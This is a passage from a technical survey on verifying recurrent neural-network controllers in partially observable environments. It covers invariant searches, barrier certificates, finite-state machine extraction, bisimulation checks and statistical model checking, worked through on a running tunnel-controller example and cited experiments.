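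The minimal search starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. It stops with a proof when a step adds nothing new and every state found so far is safe. The result is exactly the set of reachable states, the smallest invariant. The printed algorithm omits a check that the initial states themselves are safe, but this is easy to add. If the search finds an unsafe state, it has found a violation, unless it used bound propagation, in which case the answer is "unknown".

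On version A, the minimal search finds h = 0 in idle and h = 1 with a warning outstanding, and it finishes after two steps. On version C it never finishes, because every silent step after a warning produces a new value of h.

The maximal search starts from all states, including infeasible ones, and computes which states are still possible after one step, two steps and so on. If every state still possible after t steps is safe, then every run is safe from step t onwards, and the verifier only has to check the steps before t, starting from the true initial states.

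This search succeeds on version C. Here h lies between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if a warning is outstanding and h is below 0.5. The worst starting point is h = 0 with a warning outstanding. After 18 steps without a signal, h has risen to about 0.51, and every state still possible is safe. The same search never succeeds on version A, because without a signal the infeasible state h = 0 with a warning outstanding leads back to itself.

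### Cart Pole: which controllers are safe forever

Hosseini and colleagues tested both searches on Cart Pole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole by moving left and right. The controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle θ. The property is that θ is always at most ε and the cart is always within distance 1 of the centre. The pole starts upright with the cart at the centre, and each search could go up to nine steps deep.

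| Recurrent layers | Verdict | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Violates the property for all four values of ε (π/40, π/30, π/20, π/10) | 2–3 seconds |
| One layer of 32 units | Proved safe for ε = π/40; timed out at π/30 and π/10 | 41 seconds for the proof; the time limit was 10,000 |
| Two layers of 16 units | Proved safe for all four values | 5–12 seconds |

A pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within any looser limit, so the proof for the 32-unit controller, if correct, also covers the cases that timed out. As printed, the property limits the angle on one side only, so it doesn't by itself rule out the pole falling the other way. The verdicts apply only to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion, and even a small modelling error could eventually matter over an endless run.

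The search depths reported for the two-layer controller are another reason for caution. Hosseini and colleagues report that the maximal search proved the controller safe at depth 1 for the three tighter limits. In the algorithm as printed, success at depth 1 means that every state of the model satisfies the property, but the model includes cart positions up to 4.8 from the centre, well outside the limit of 1. The paper also reports that the loosest limit, π/10, needed a minimal invariant at depth 2, although any set that satisfies a tighter limit also satisfies this one. The software may differ from the printed algorithm, or the reported depths may be wrong. The claim that this controller balances the pole indefinitely therefore needs an independent check of the invariant, which only requires testing the three conditions at the start of this section.

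### Loops that disprove "eventually"

A run that violates an "eventually" property is infinite, so a solver can't write it out. It can instead look for a lasso, a finite run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. Both the environment's state and the controller's hidden state must match. The environment can then repeat its choices and keep the system in the loop forever.

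In version A, a warning followed by silence gives a lasso for "the controller eventually enters". After the warning, h is 1 and stays at 1, so the second step repeats the first step's state. In version C, silence after a warning never produces the same h twice, so the solver has to find another loop, such as a warning at every step.

Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso correctly, but their printed search uses a weaker test. It checks whether some state is possible at two different times, even if different runs reach it. If a counter starts at 1 or 2 and falls by 1 at each step, with 0 as the goal, every run reaches the goal within two steps. But the value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the search wrongly reports that some run never reaches the goal. Adding equations that require a single run to be in the same state at both times corrects the error.

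This matters for the pendulum experiment because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, so many runs are possible. The property is that the controller eventually swings the pendulum up to a height of at least 1 − ε, for four values of ε between 0.15 and 0.01. A bounded check can prove this by showing that every run reaches the height within a fixed number of steps, and lasso search can disprove it. The experiment ran both methods up to 20 steps.

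A controller with a single layer of ten units performed worst of the three. For a controller with two layers of ten, the search timed out on the three most demanding heights, which remain unresolved. Bound propagation alone resolved none of the cases.

### Barrier certificates and fading memory

An invariant can also be defined by a function. A barrier certificate assigns a number B to every state of the closed loop. B is at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step takes B from 0 or below to above 0. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

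For version A of the tunnel controller, let m be 1 while a warning is outstanding and 0 otherwise. Then B = m(0.5 − h) is a barrier certificate. B starts at 0, is −0.5 while a warning is outstanding, and returns to 0 at the all-clear. A simpler condition, often easier to check, is that B never increases. This B fails that condition because it rises at the all-clear.

Contraction can also provide a guarantee for all time. A recurrent network is contracting if the distance between any two hidden states that receive the same inputs shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Versions B and C are contracting with a factor of 0.9. Version A is not, because without a signal two different values of h stay the same distance apart.

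In a contracting network, old inputs have almost no effect on the hidden state. A verifier can therefore start with every hidden state in a bounded range and run the network for enough steps that, for any given recent inputs, only a narrow range of hidden states remains possible. This is why the maximal search worked for version C.

Contraction doesn't imply safety, though, as version B shows. It also conflicts with the purpose of the tunnel controller's memory. If two histories end in n silent steps, one with a warning outstanding and one without, their values of h differ by at most 0.9ⁿ. If the controller's decision has any margin for error, then for large n it must take the same action in both cases. Version B enters in both, which breaks the rule when a warning is outstanding. Version C waits in both, even when it could safely enter. Only a memory that doesn't fade, such as version A's,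 can reliably distinguish the two histories after an arbitrarily long silence.

In a closed loop, the network's contraction also doesn't guarantee that the environment's state stays within bounds, because the network's actions affect its later inputs.

### A real-valued memory with a stated meaning

A controller's infinite memory doesn't have to prevent a safety proof if someone states what the memory means. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027) build such controllers automatically in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*. Each controller stores real numbers in its memory and comes with a formula that relates them to the parts of the environment it can't see.

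In their introductory example, a robot moves one unit to the right at each step and can change its altitude y by up to 1. At position 7 it must pass through a wall with two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot can't observe its altitude. At position 1, a beacon reports the altitude plus a bias b, which is +1 or −1 and is never revealed to the robot.

The controller stores the beacon's reading in a number w and adds each of its later moves to w. The stated relation is:

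(b = +1 and y = w − 1) or (b = −1 and y = w + 1).

The controller then steers w to 1.5. Suppose the beacon reports 5, so the true altitude is 4 or 6. The robot moves down by 1 three times and then by 0.5. Its altitude is now either 0.5, in the lower door, or 2.5, in the upper one. It passes safely in both cases, even though the controller has not determined which door it used.

The relation must be precise enough to exclude unsafe states. The simpler statement that y lies between w − 1 and w + 1 is also true, but at w = 1.5 it allows an altitude of 1.5, which is inside the wall. Bounds on h alone have the same problem in the tunnel example.

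Pan and colleagues prove safety with what they call an epistemic certificate. It consists of a relation between memory values and environment states, like the one above, and a set of "winning" memory values. It must meet three conditions:

- The initial memory value is winning and compatible with every initial state.
- Every state compatible with a winning memory value is safe.
- After every possible step from a winning memory value and a compatible state, the updated memory value is again winning and compatible with the new state.

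These are the three conditions for a safe inductive invariant, applied to pairs of an environment state and a memory value. In the example, a memory value is winning between the beacon and the wall if enough moves remain to bring w to a value between 1 and 2. At position x, w must therefore lie between x − 6 and 9 − x.

Their tool, Verena, finds the memory before the controller. It explores a limited number of steps and computes which environment states are still possible after each history. It then looks for descriptions of these states that differ only in their constants. For example, a reading of 1.5 leaves altitudes 0.5 and 2.5 possible, while a reading of 2.5 leaves 1.5 and 3.5, so the tool replaces the reading with the variable w. Finally, it searches for actions and memory updates that keep the memory value winning forever. If it finds none, it explores more steps and tries again.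 The process may never end, since the general problem is undecidable.

Verena solved 29 of 30 benchmarks involving drones, robots, landers and internet congestion control, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. The 29 include cases where it proved that no safe controller exists. All the benchmarks have real-valued environments and actions that can be described in linear arithmetic.

These controllers choose actions and update memory using short lists of cases, such as "if the robot is past the beacon, add the last move to w", rather than neural networks. The same three conditions could prove a recurrent controller safe, with h as the memory value. But training produces only the functions upd and act, so the verifier has to find the relation between h and the unseen part of the environment.

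## Extracting a finite-state machine through a quantized bottleneck

Extraction replaces a recurrent controller's hidden vectors with a finite set of memory nodes, so that ordinary model checking applies. The model checker's result holds for all time steps and can include exact probabilities, but it describes the extracted machine and carries over to the trained network only if both choose the same actions. The extraction methods below test this agreement only on sampled runs.

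### From hidden vectors to a table

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed the method to make trained controllers easier to understand. It produces a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which the current state determines the action. The main component is a quantized bottleneck, a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) whose middle layer has B units, each limited to the values −1, 0 and 1. For an input x, it computes

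b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))),

where the encoder E compresses x to B numbers, "quantize" rounds each of them to one of the three values, and the decoder D reconstructs x from the result. The method has six steps:

1. Run the trained controller and record its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each observation. For Atari games, Koul and colleagues let the controller play normally for a random number of steps and then replaced its action with a random one 30% of the time, to make the recordings more varied.
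2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block gradient-based training, so the training treats rounding as if it left its input unchanged.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network. The hidden state now passes through its autoencoder between one step and the next, so the network can remember only what the rounded code preserves.
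4. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the modified network to match the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network and record every transition: the old code, the observation's code, the new code and the action. Each distinct hidden code becomes a state and each distinct observation code becomes an input symbol. The transitions fill in a table with a row for each state and a column for each symbol.
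6. Minimize the machine by merging states that the table gives no reason to keep apart, then merging symbols that have the same effect in every state.

Koul and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, which built a separate machine as a proxy for the network. Their bottleneck is inside the network, but the extracted machine can still differ from the original controller. Rounding loses information, fine-tuning changes the weights, and the table contains only the transitions that occurred in the recorded runs.

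### State counts and scores

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In Mode Counter, the environment switches between four hidden modes, and the controller must choose the action that matches the current one. One version requires only the current observation, another only counting steps, and a third both. The smallest correct machines have 4, 10 and 10 states respectively. The method recovered them in 11 of 12 settings, from tables with up to 91 states. In the remaining setting, the table had 50 states and the score was 98%. Either autoencoder on its own gave a perfect score there, so the loss came from their combined errors.

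The second test used the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. With 16 units in the bottleneck, the machines for six of the rules had 14 to 316 states before reduction and 2 to 5 after, and they classified every test string correctly. The machine for the remaining rule, which requires the numbers of 1s and 0s to differ by a multiple of three, had 11 states, although three are enough. The network itself was only 99% accurate on that rule. Each test used 100 strings of at most 50 symbols, so a machine with a perfect score could still disagree with its network on longer strings.

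For the Atari games, no correct machine was known in advance. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
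| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In Breakout, the machine scored about half as much as the original network, and Koul and colleagues traced the loss to a rare situation. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The network does this, but the machine doesn't, so the game times out. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error, and rare situations contribute very little to that average. This is a serious weakness for safety verification, because violations often occur in rare situations.

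### One recording, two opposite machines

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) shows that minimization merges states with different meanings. In Pong, for example, frames that look quite different to a person lead to the same state of the minimized machine. A designer therefore can't safely label a state "ball approaching", for instance.

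Their figures also show a problem for verification. Before minimization, one of their Pong machines had 383 states, and each led to only one next state, so the machine played a fixed sequence of actions whatever was on the screen. After minimization it had three states, and in all three the next state depended on the observation. The machine scored a perfect 21 both before and after minimization.

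This is possible because most of the table is blank. With 383 states and 369 observation symbols, it has 141,327 cells, and a run of n steps can fill at most n of them. The minimization algorithm can fill a blank cell with whatever value lets two states merge. Both machines reproduce the recorded games, but they could respond differently from each other if the ball appeared somewhere new, and the original network might differ from both.

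Danesh and colleagues tested whether the observations mattered by removing branches from the unminimized machines and replaying the games. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every branch without lowering the score. One Pong machine branched on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but this branching didn't affect how well it played.

These games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same frames. Lunar Lander is not deterministic, and its minimized machines scored 165 and 147, compared with 180 and 205 before minimization. If minimization had preserved the machines' behaviour on every input, the scores should have differed only by chance. New runs probably reached blank cells in the transition table that minimization had filled in wrongly.

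### Model checking the extracted controller

Carr and colleagues combined extraction with model checking in 2020. They trained an LSTM to control a POMDP, then extracted a finite-state controller from the LSTM. Because the POMDP has finitely many observations, they needed an autoencoder only for the hidden state. A probabilistic model checker then computed how likely the extracted controller was to satisfy the specification in the POMDP.

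If the probability is too low, the model checker also identifies critical pairs, each consisting of a memory node and an environment state from which the chance of success is too small. There are two possible remedies: adding a unit to the bottleneck, which allows more nodes, or retraining the network. To choose between them, Carr and colleagues compute the entropy of the controller's action probabilities at each critical pair,

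H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm. H is 0 if the controller always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses all actions equally often. A high average suggests that the network hasn't learned what to do there, so it needs more training data. A low average suggests that the controller has a definite policy but too little memory to distinguish situations that require different actions.

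The five-state example introduced earlier shows the whole loop. The first extracted controller has one node and always chooses "up", so it reaches the goal with probability 1/3, below the required 0.9. The three starting states look identical, and the controller never reaches the goal from two of them, s0 and s1. The critical pairs are therefore the node with s0 and the node with s1. Since the controller always chooses "up", the entropy is 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the procedure adds a node. The new controller alternates between "up" and "down" and reaches the goal from all three starting states.

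The 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues describes the entropy rule in two opposite ways. In the preprint, the outline adds memory when entropy is high and retrains otherwise, while the detailed section retrains when entropy is high. The published version has the same contradiction and also gives overlapping conditions, retraining when entropy is above the threshold and adding memory when it is at or above the threshold. The journal extension, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), resolves the contradiction by retraining above the threshold and adding memory at or below it, which agrees with the worked example.

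The procedure generates new runs that start from the critical states. It chooses the action probabilities for these runs by solving a linear program that, for each observation, maximizes the lowest chance of success among the environment states that produce that observation. The network is then retrained on these runs, and the procedure extracts and checks a new controller.

Model checking takes very little of the total time. On a 5 × 5 navigation problem, the whole procedure took 312 seconds, including 206 for training and 2.2 for model checking. The largest problem solved in the journal article had about four million states and took 17 hours.

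### How close to optimal?

Carr and colleagues tested the method on three families of problems. In Maze and Grid, the controller must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In Navigation, it must reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles, and is scored by its probability of success. The 2020 paper describes the extracted controllers as within 2% of the optimum. The table compares them with the better result from two conventional POMDP solvers, where a result was available.

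| Problem | Extracted controller | Best solver result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 4.33 steps | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | 5.34 steps | 5.23 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5) | 13.29 steps | 12.04 | 10.4% |
| Maze(10) | 23.02 steps | none | unknown |
| Grid(3) | 2.90 steps | 2.88 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4) | 4.20 steps | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | 5.91 steps | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Grid(10) | 12.92 steps | none | unknown |
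| Grid(25) | 35.32 steps | none | unknown |
| Navigation(4) | 0.92 | 0.93 (a bound) | 1.1% |
| Navigation(5) | 0.95 | none | unknown |
| Navigation(10) | 0.90 | none | unknown |
| Navigation(20) | 0.98 | none | unknown |

The claim holds for four of the seven problems with a solver result. Maze(2) narrowly misses the 2% limit, while Maze(5) and Grid(5) miss it by a wide margin. The other six problems have no known optimum to compare with.

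The journal article repeats the 2% claim, although some of its new problems show larger gaps. On a delivery task with slippery floors, the extracted controller succeeds with probability 0.80, compared with 0.90 for a solver. Including the specification's automaton in the training model raises the controller's probability to 0.85. On one version of RockSample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks, the controller earns 15.0 and the solver 19.2. The article also lists Navigation(10) at 0.85 instead of the earlier 0.90, with the same runtime, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

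The method's main advantage is scale, since it produced controllers for problems on which the solvers ran out of memory. But a near-optimal controller can still be unsafe. With a success probability of 0.95 in Navigation(5), one run in twenty hits an obstacle or never reaches the target.

### A safe machine and an unsafe network

These probabilities are exact for the extracted controller, up to the model checker's numerical precision. However, according to the journal article, "the guarantees do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". For instance, in the five-state example, the network trained on three sample runs would choose "up" at the first step with probability 0.67, while the verified two-node controller always chooses "up".

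A verification result for the extracted machine carries over to the original network if both controllers choose each action with the same probability after every history the machine can encounter. They then choose among the same actions at the first step, face the same possible observations at the second, and so on. The two closed loops therefore have the same runs with the same probabilities, so they satisfy the same properties.

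Version B of the tunnel controller, whose memory of a warning fades by 10% at each silent step, shows how a machine can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the recordings contain only runs in which an all-clear comes within six steps of the latest warning. The recorded hidden states are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. A bottleneck with a single unit can assign one code to 0 and another to the six larger values. The recorded transitions then fill the whole table:

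| Node and action | After a warning | After no signal | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: enter | Warned | Clear | Clear |
| Warned: wait | Warned | Warned | Clear |

This is the same two-node machine that represented version A earlier, so it always satisfies the tunnel rule. It also matches version B at every recorded step. But version B enters the tunnel at the seventh silent step after a warning, while the warning is still outstanding.

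This fault occurs even though the table is complete. The machine stays in the "warned" node during silence, which is correct for every recorded value of h. But h keeps shrinking and eventually falls below 0.5, while the machine stays in the same node.

More recordings would help only if they included a long enough silence. Suppose that after a warning, each step brings an all-clear with probability 1/2 and otherwise no signal. A warning then leads to a violation with probability 1/128, and a recording with 100 warnings has a 46% chance of containing no violation. If the memory faded by 1% per step instead of 10%, a violation would need 69 silent steps in a row, and almost no recording would include that many.

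If the environment guarantees an all-clear within six steps of every warning, the machine and version B agree on every possible history. The proof then covers the network too, but only because of that guarantee.

A counterexample is easier to transfer from the machine to the network than a proof is. If the model checker finds a run in which the machine breaks the rule, the designer can feed the same observations to the network and see whether it chooses the same actions. No single run can confirm that a proof about the machine also holds for the network.

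### What a proof of agreement requires

To prove that a machine and a deterministic network always agree, a verifier can assign a region of hidden states to each node and check three conditions:

- The initial hidden state is in the initial node's region.
- Every hidden state in a node's region produces that node's action.
- For each observation, the network's update takes the whole region into the region of the machine's next node.

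Such a relation is a bisimulation, and it works like an inductive invariant for the machine and the network running together on the same observations.

The two-node machine for version B fails this check. The "warned" region must contain 1 and can contain only values of at least 0.5, where the controller waits. Repeated silence takes h from 1 to below 0.5, so no suitable region exists.

A machine with eight nodes passes. One node covers all values below 0.5, and its action is to enter the tunnel. The action at the other seven is to wait, and their regions begin at 0.5, 0.556, 0.617, 0.686, 0.762, 0.847 and 0.941. Multiplying by 0.9 moves each of these regions into the one below it, a warning leads to the top region, and an all-clear leads to the bottom one. This machine behaves exactly like version B, so a finite machine can represent a fading memory exactly if it has the right nodes. The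 model checker therefore finds the violation at the seventh silent step.

Proving safety can require less than full agreement between the controller and the extracted machine. In version C, h never falls below 0.5 while a warning is outstanding, but the controller also starts waiting after a long silence with no warning, when the two-node machine would enter. Version C still always waits when the machine waits, which is enough for the tunnel rule. The proof uses the same invariant as in the previous section, with the machine's node in place of the monitor's state, so extraction saves no work here. The proof also relies on the signals not depending on the controller's actions. Otherwise, the check would have to track the environment as well.

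For controllers that choose actions at random, a bound on the disagreement can be enough. Suppose that after every history the machine can encounter, the two controllers' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most ε. It is then possible to run them side by side so that they choose different actions with probability at most ε at each step. If the machine's runs last N steps on average and violate the rule with probability v, the network violates it with probability at most

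v + εN.

With v = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and N = 50, the bound is 0.06. A model checker can compute v and N from the machine, but ε must hold for every history, including those missing from the recordings. For a controller that runs forever, N is infinite and the bound is useless unless ε is 0.

No general algorithm can decide whether such a machine and network are equivalent. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves this for probabilistic automata and ReLU recurrent language models. Approximating the largest difference between the two over a finite set of strings is at least NP-hard. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes finding an exactly equivalent automaton as much harder than finding one that appears to match, even for networks that only accept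 or reject strings.

Error bounds exist for feed-forward networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) measures the distance between a network and its compressed version by comparing their outputs on the same inputs. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) shows that if merging similar neurons has caused an error of at most ε before a layer, the error after it is at most aε + b. The factor a grows with the number of neurons and the size of the weights. The same kind of bound, applied at every step of a recurrent network, would build up like the rounding errors discussed earlier and stay limited over time only if a is below 1.

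### Running the machine instead of the network

A designer can deploy the extracted machine instead of the network, which removes the need to show that the two agree. The network is then only a means of finding a good controller, and the proof applies to the controller that runs. The machine's memory is a node number, so rounding errors can't accumulate in it.

This works best when the POMDP has a finite set of observations. In the Atari experiments, a neural network still has to convert each image into an input symbol, and a proof about the table doesn't show that the network will convert a new image correctly. Those experiments also had no formal model of the game to verify against.

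A deployed machine also needs a response to every observation. Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with random variation and found that separate episodes mostly visited different states. A machine built from recordings of such episodes would often reach a blank cell in its transition table. The verifier can handle blanks soundly by assuming that any node and action may follow, but this can raise false alarms. The deployed machine still needs a rule for choosing a node and action.

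The alternative is to fill in the table by querying the modified network for every combination of node and observation. The resulting table is exact if the rounded code is the only memory the network carries from one step to the next. Carr and colleagues say their bottleneck is just before the output layer, and according to the journal article, the same node, action and observation may lead to different next nodes. If that happens, the node doesn't contain everything the network remembers, and a table with one next node per cell can't reproduce the network exactly.

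A complete table can also be very large. A bottleneck with B units has up to 3^B codes. That is 6,561 codes for 8 units and about 3.4 × 10³⁰ for 64 units, the smaller of the two sizes Koul and colleagues used for Atari. Their recorded runs reached at most 2,621 codes, but other histories may reach more. Carr and colleagues found that performance barely improved beyond six to eight nodes on most of their problems, so a useful controller may need far fewer nodes than the bottleneck allows.

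### Training with discrete memory

If a network has discrete memory from the start and finitely many possible observations, it can be converted to a finite-state machine without loss, because its complete transition table describes the same controller. Koul and colleagues tried to train such networks directly but couldn't get high scores on Atari games, so they began with ordinary recurrent networks.

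*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) considers two approaches. The first trains the bottleneck together with the rest of the network, using the same objective. The second trains an ordinary network, then clusters its hidden states with a standard algorithm and treats each cluster as a node of the finite-state machine. Clustering makes it easy to choose the number of nodes, but it can group hidden states that later lead to different actions, as can a bottleneck added after training.

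Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an ordinary recurrent network and then a second network with discrete memory to imitate it. The designer chooses the number of memory nodes directly, which avoids the 3^B growth. During training, the second network's memory is a list of weights over the nodes, so it can be trained with gradients, and the weights gradually concentrate on a single node. The method then queries the second network for every node and observation, and the model checker Storm evaluates the resulting controller. This controller can move between nodes at random, which a quantized bottleneck doesn't support.

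On seven POMDPs with up to 520,000 states, machines with three nodes on average performed 1% to 5% worse than the original networks. In a drone problem, the network succeeded in an estimated 61% of runs, the machine in 58%, and a conventional solver's controller in 40%. The solver did better on a rock-collecting problem. The networks' figures come from 512 simulations each, whereas the model checker computed the machines' figures from the full model.

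Hudák and colleagues train the machine to match the network's decisions on sampled runs and give no bound on how far the two may differ elsewhere. Their proof therefore covers the machine, which is also the controller they intend to use. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists the verification of recurrent controllers as an open challenge.

A small memory reduces performance more on more demanding tasks. In one experiment, a single controller had to avoid obstacles in 7,056 variants of an environment. As the original network improved during training, the performance gap between it and the extracted machine widened. A network with continuous memory, trained to imitate the original, matched its performance, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the machine's limited memory.

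## Estimating safety from sampled runs

A designer can run the network many times in a simulator, without extracting a machine from it, and count how often it violates the safety property. Statistical model checking uses that count to bound the probability of a violation. The bound holds only with a stated confidence and only for the simulated environment.

### How many runs are enough

Each run starts from an initial state drawn at random, with the hidden state and the monitor at their starting values. The simulator samples the environment's next state at every step, and the run ends when the monitor reaches its bad state or the horizon ends.

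Let p be the true probability that a run breaks the rule, and let p̂ be the fraction of N independent runs that did. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

To keep that chance at or below δ, the designer needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = ln 40/0.0002 runs, which rounds up to 18,445. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs.

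*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against this formula because it requires more runs than necessary. The paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error and confidence.

If no run fails, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter bound. When each run has probability p of failing, the probability of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. This is below 0.05 whenever p is above roughly ln(20)/N, so after N clean runs the designer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. It takes 299 clean runs to get the bound below 1%.

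Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its confidence intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. This is weaker than soundness in the earlier sections, where a "safe" verdict is always right. Many tools don't meet even this weaker standard by default. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs default to a sound method, compared with only two of the ten that let the user fix the error instead.

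The textbook interval for the failure rate, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), is misleading when no sampled run fails. After 100 runs without a failure, p̂ is 0, so the interval has zero width and implies a failure rate of exactly 0.

### The verdict on version B

Version B of the tunnel controller enters too early at the seventh silent step after a warning. If each run begins with a warning and ends at the next signal or when the controller enters, the failure rate depends only on how often the environment stays silent.

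| Environment after the warning | Probability that a run fails | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All-clear with probability 1/2 at each step, otherwise silence | 1/128 | 382 |
| Warning, all-clear and silence equally likely | 1/2,187 | about 6,550 |
| All-clear with probability 0.9, otherwise silence | 1/10,000,000 | about 30 million |

In the first environment, 100 runs miss the fault 46% of the time. When they do, the designer would report a failure rate of at most 3%. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 0.78%, but Version B is still unsafe.

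Version A never fails, but sampling can't establish that. A million clean runs lower the bound on its failure probability to three in a million, and no number of runs lowers it to zero. In the third environment, a million runs of version B would all be clean about 90% of the time, so sampling would usually give the same result for both controllers.

Whether a rate of one violation in ten million warnings is acceptable depends on how the controller is used. If 1,000 vehicles each receive 100 warnings a day, the expected rate across the fleet is about one violation every 100 days.

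### Stopping early

Sampling until the interval is narrow enough breaks its guarantee, because the same results then determine both the estimate and the stopping time. Budde and colleagues calculated that even the Clopper–Pearson interval can fall short of its stated confidence level if a tool recomputes it after every run and stops this way. A sound alternative is to use a first batch of runs for a rough estimate, then calculate how many more are necessary.

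Sometimes the designer only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold. In *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues compare tests for this purpose, including the sequential probability ratio test, which lets sampling stop early.

Suppose the designer wants to distinguish a failure rate of at most 0.1% from one of at least 1%. After N runs with d failures, the test computes how much more probable these results are under the lower rate:

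(0.001/0.01)^d × (0.999/0.99)^(N−d).

Each failure divides this ratio by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by about 1.009. If the test stops when the ratio reaches 20 or 1/20, the chance of wrongly choosing either rate is at most 5%. The test accepts the lower rate after 332 clean runs and rejects it if two failures occur in the first 179 runs.

If the true rate lies between the two thresholds, the test may return either answer. Version B's rate in the first environment, 0.78%, is between them, so the test could pass Version B. Moving the thresholds closer together would narrow this range but require more runs.

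### Why the hidden vector is no obstacle

None of these formulas depends on the size of the hidden state. The simulator only has to carry the current hidden-state vector from one step to the next, whether it has 10 entries or 10,000, without listing the possible vectors. *Statistical Model Checking* (2019), a survey of the field, accordingly treats a stochastic system simply as a family of random variables indexed by time, and expresses properties in a bounded version of LTL.

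Sampling needs no special treatment of a recurrent network's gates, because the simulator only has to evaluate them. The simulator can also run the deployed code on the deployed hardware, so that the estimate includes the effects of rounding, which proofs about exact arithmetic leave out.

### What sampling has to assume

A simulator can't sample from a non-deterministic model, because the model gives no probabilities for its choices. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* that many tools, including Prism and UPPAAL SMC, therefore choose uniformly at random. For version B, this gives the figure of 1/2,187 in the middle row of the table. If the environment's signals were chosen to cause a violation, one would occur every time, so the figure comes from the tool's default and not from anything the designer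 knows about tunnels.

A tool can instead sample strategies for the environment, simulate each one and keep the worst. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) applies strategy sampling to several objectives at once. But the worst sampled strategy may be much milder than the worst possible one. For version B, the sample would have to include a strategy that stays silent for seven steps after a warning.

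A simulation has to stop, and a run with no violation in 1,000 steps could still violate the property at step 1,001. In a finite Markov chain, the simulator can stop once the run enters a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no violation. Budde and colleagues explain that detecting such a set generally requires a lower bound on the transition probabilities and a record of visited states, which may grow to include the whole system. With a real-valued hidden state, the run may never visit the same state twice.

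The designer can instead report a rate per run or per hour, but this doesn't establish whether the rule holds over unlimited time. If warnings keep coming, version B will eventually break the rule with probability 1 in all three environments.

The estimate requires a correct simulator, because the confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If the simulator sends the all-clear with probability 0.9 when the real probability is 1/2, it understates version B's failure rate by a factor of 78,125. More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct the simulator's error.

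### When failures are rare

For rare failures, the absolute error ε stops being informative. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards make this point in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties* about events with probabilities below about one in a million. An estimate of 0 ± 0.01 is correct whether the failure rate is one in ten million or one in 200. A useful estimate needs an error that is small relative to the failure probability p, and plain sampling then takes a number of runs proportional to 1/p.

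*Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2016) surveys ways to reduce this number. The two main methods are easy to try on version B in the third environment.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator, then weights them to correct for this. For example, if the simulator sends the all-clear with probability 1/2 instead of 0.9, one run in 128 fails. Each silent step is then five times as likely as it should be, and a failing run contains seven of them, so each failure is given a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁷ = 0.0000128. Multiplying this weight by 1/128 recovers the true failure rate of one in ten million. With 18,445 runs, the typical relative error is about 8%. The correction requires the true probabilities, so the estimate can still be wrong if the simulator's probabilities are wrong.

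Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and divides the path to failure into stages. For version B, each stage can be one more silent step:

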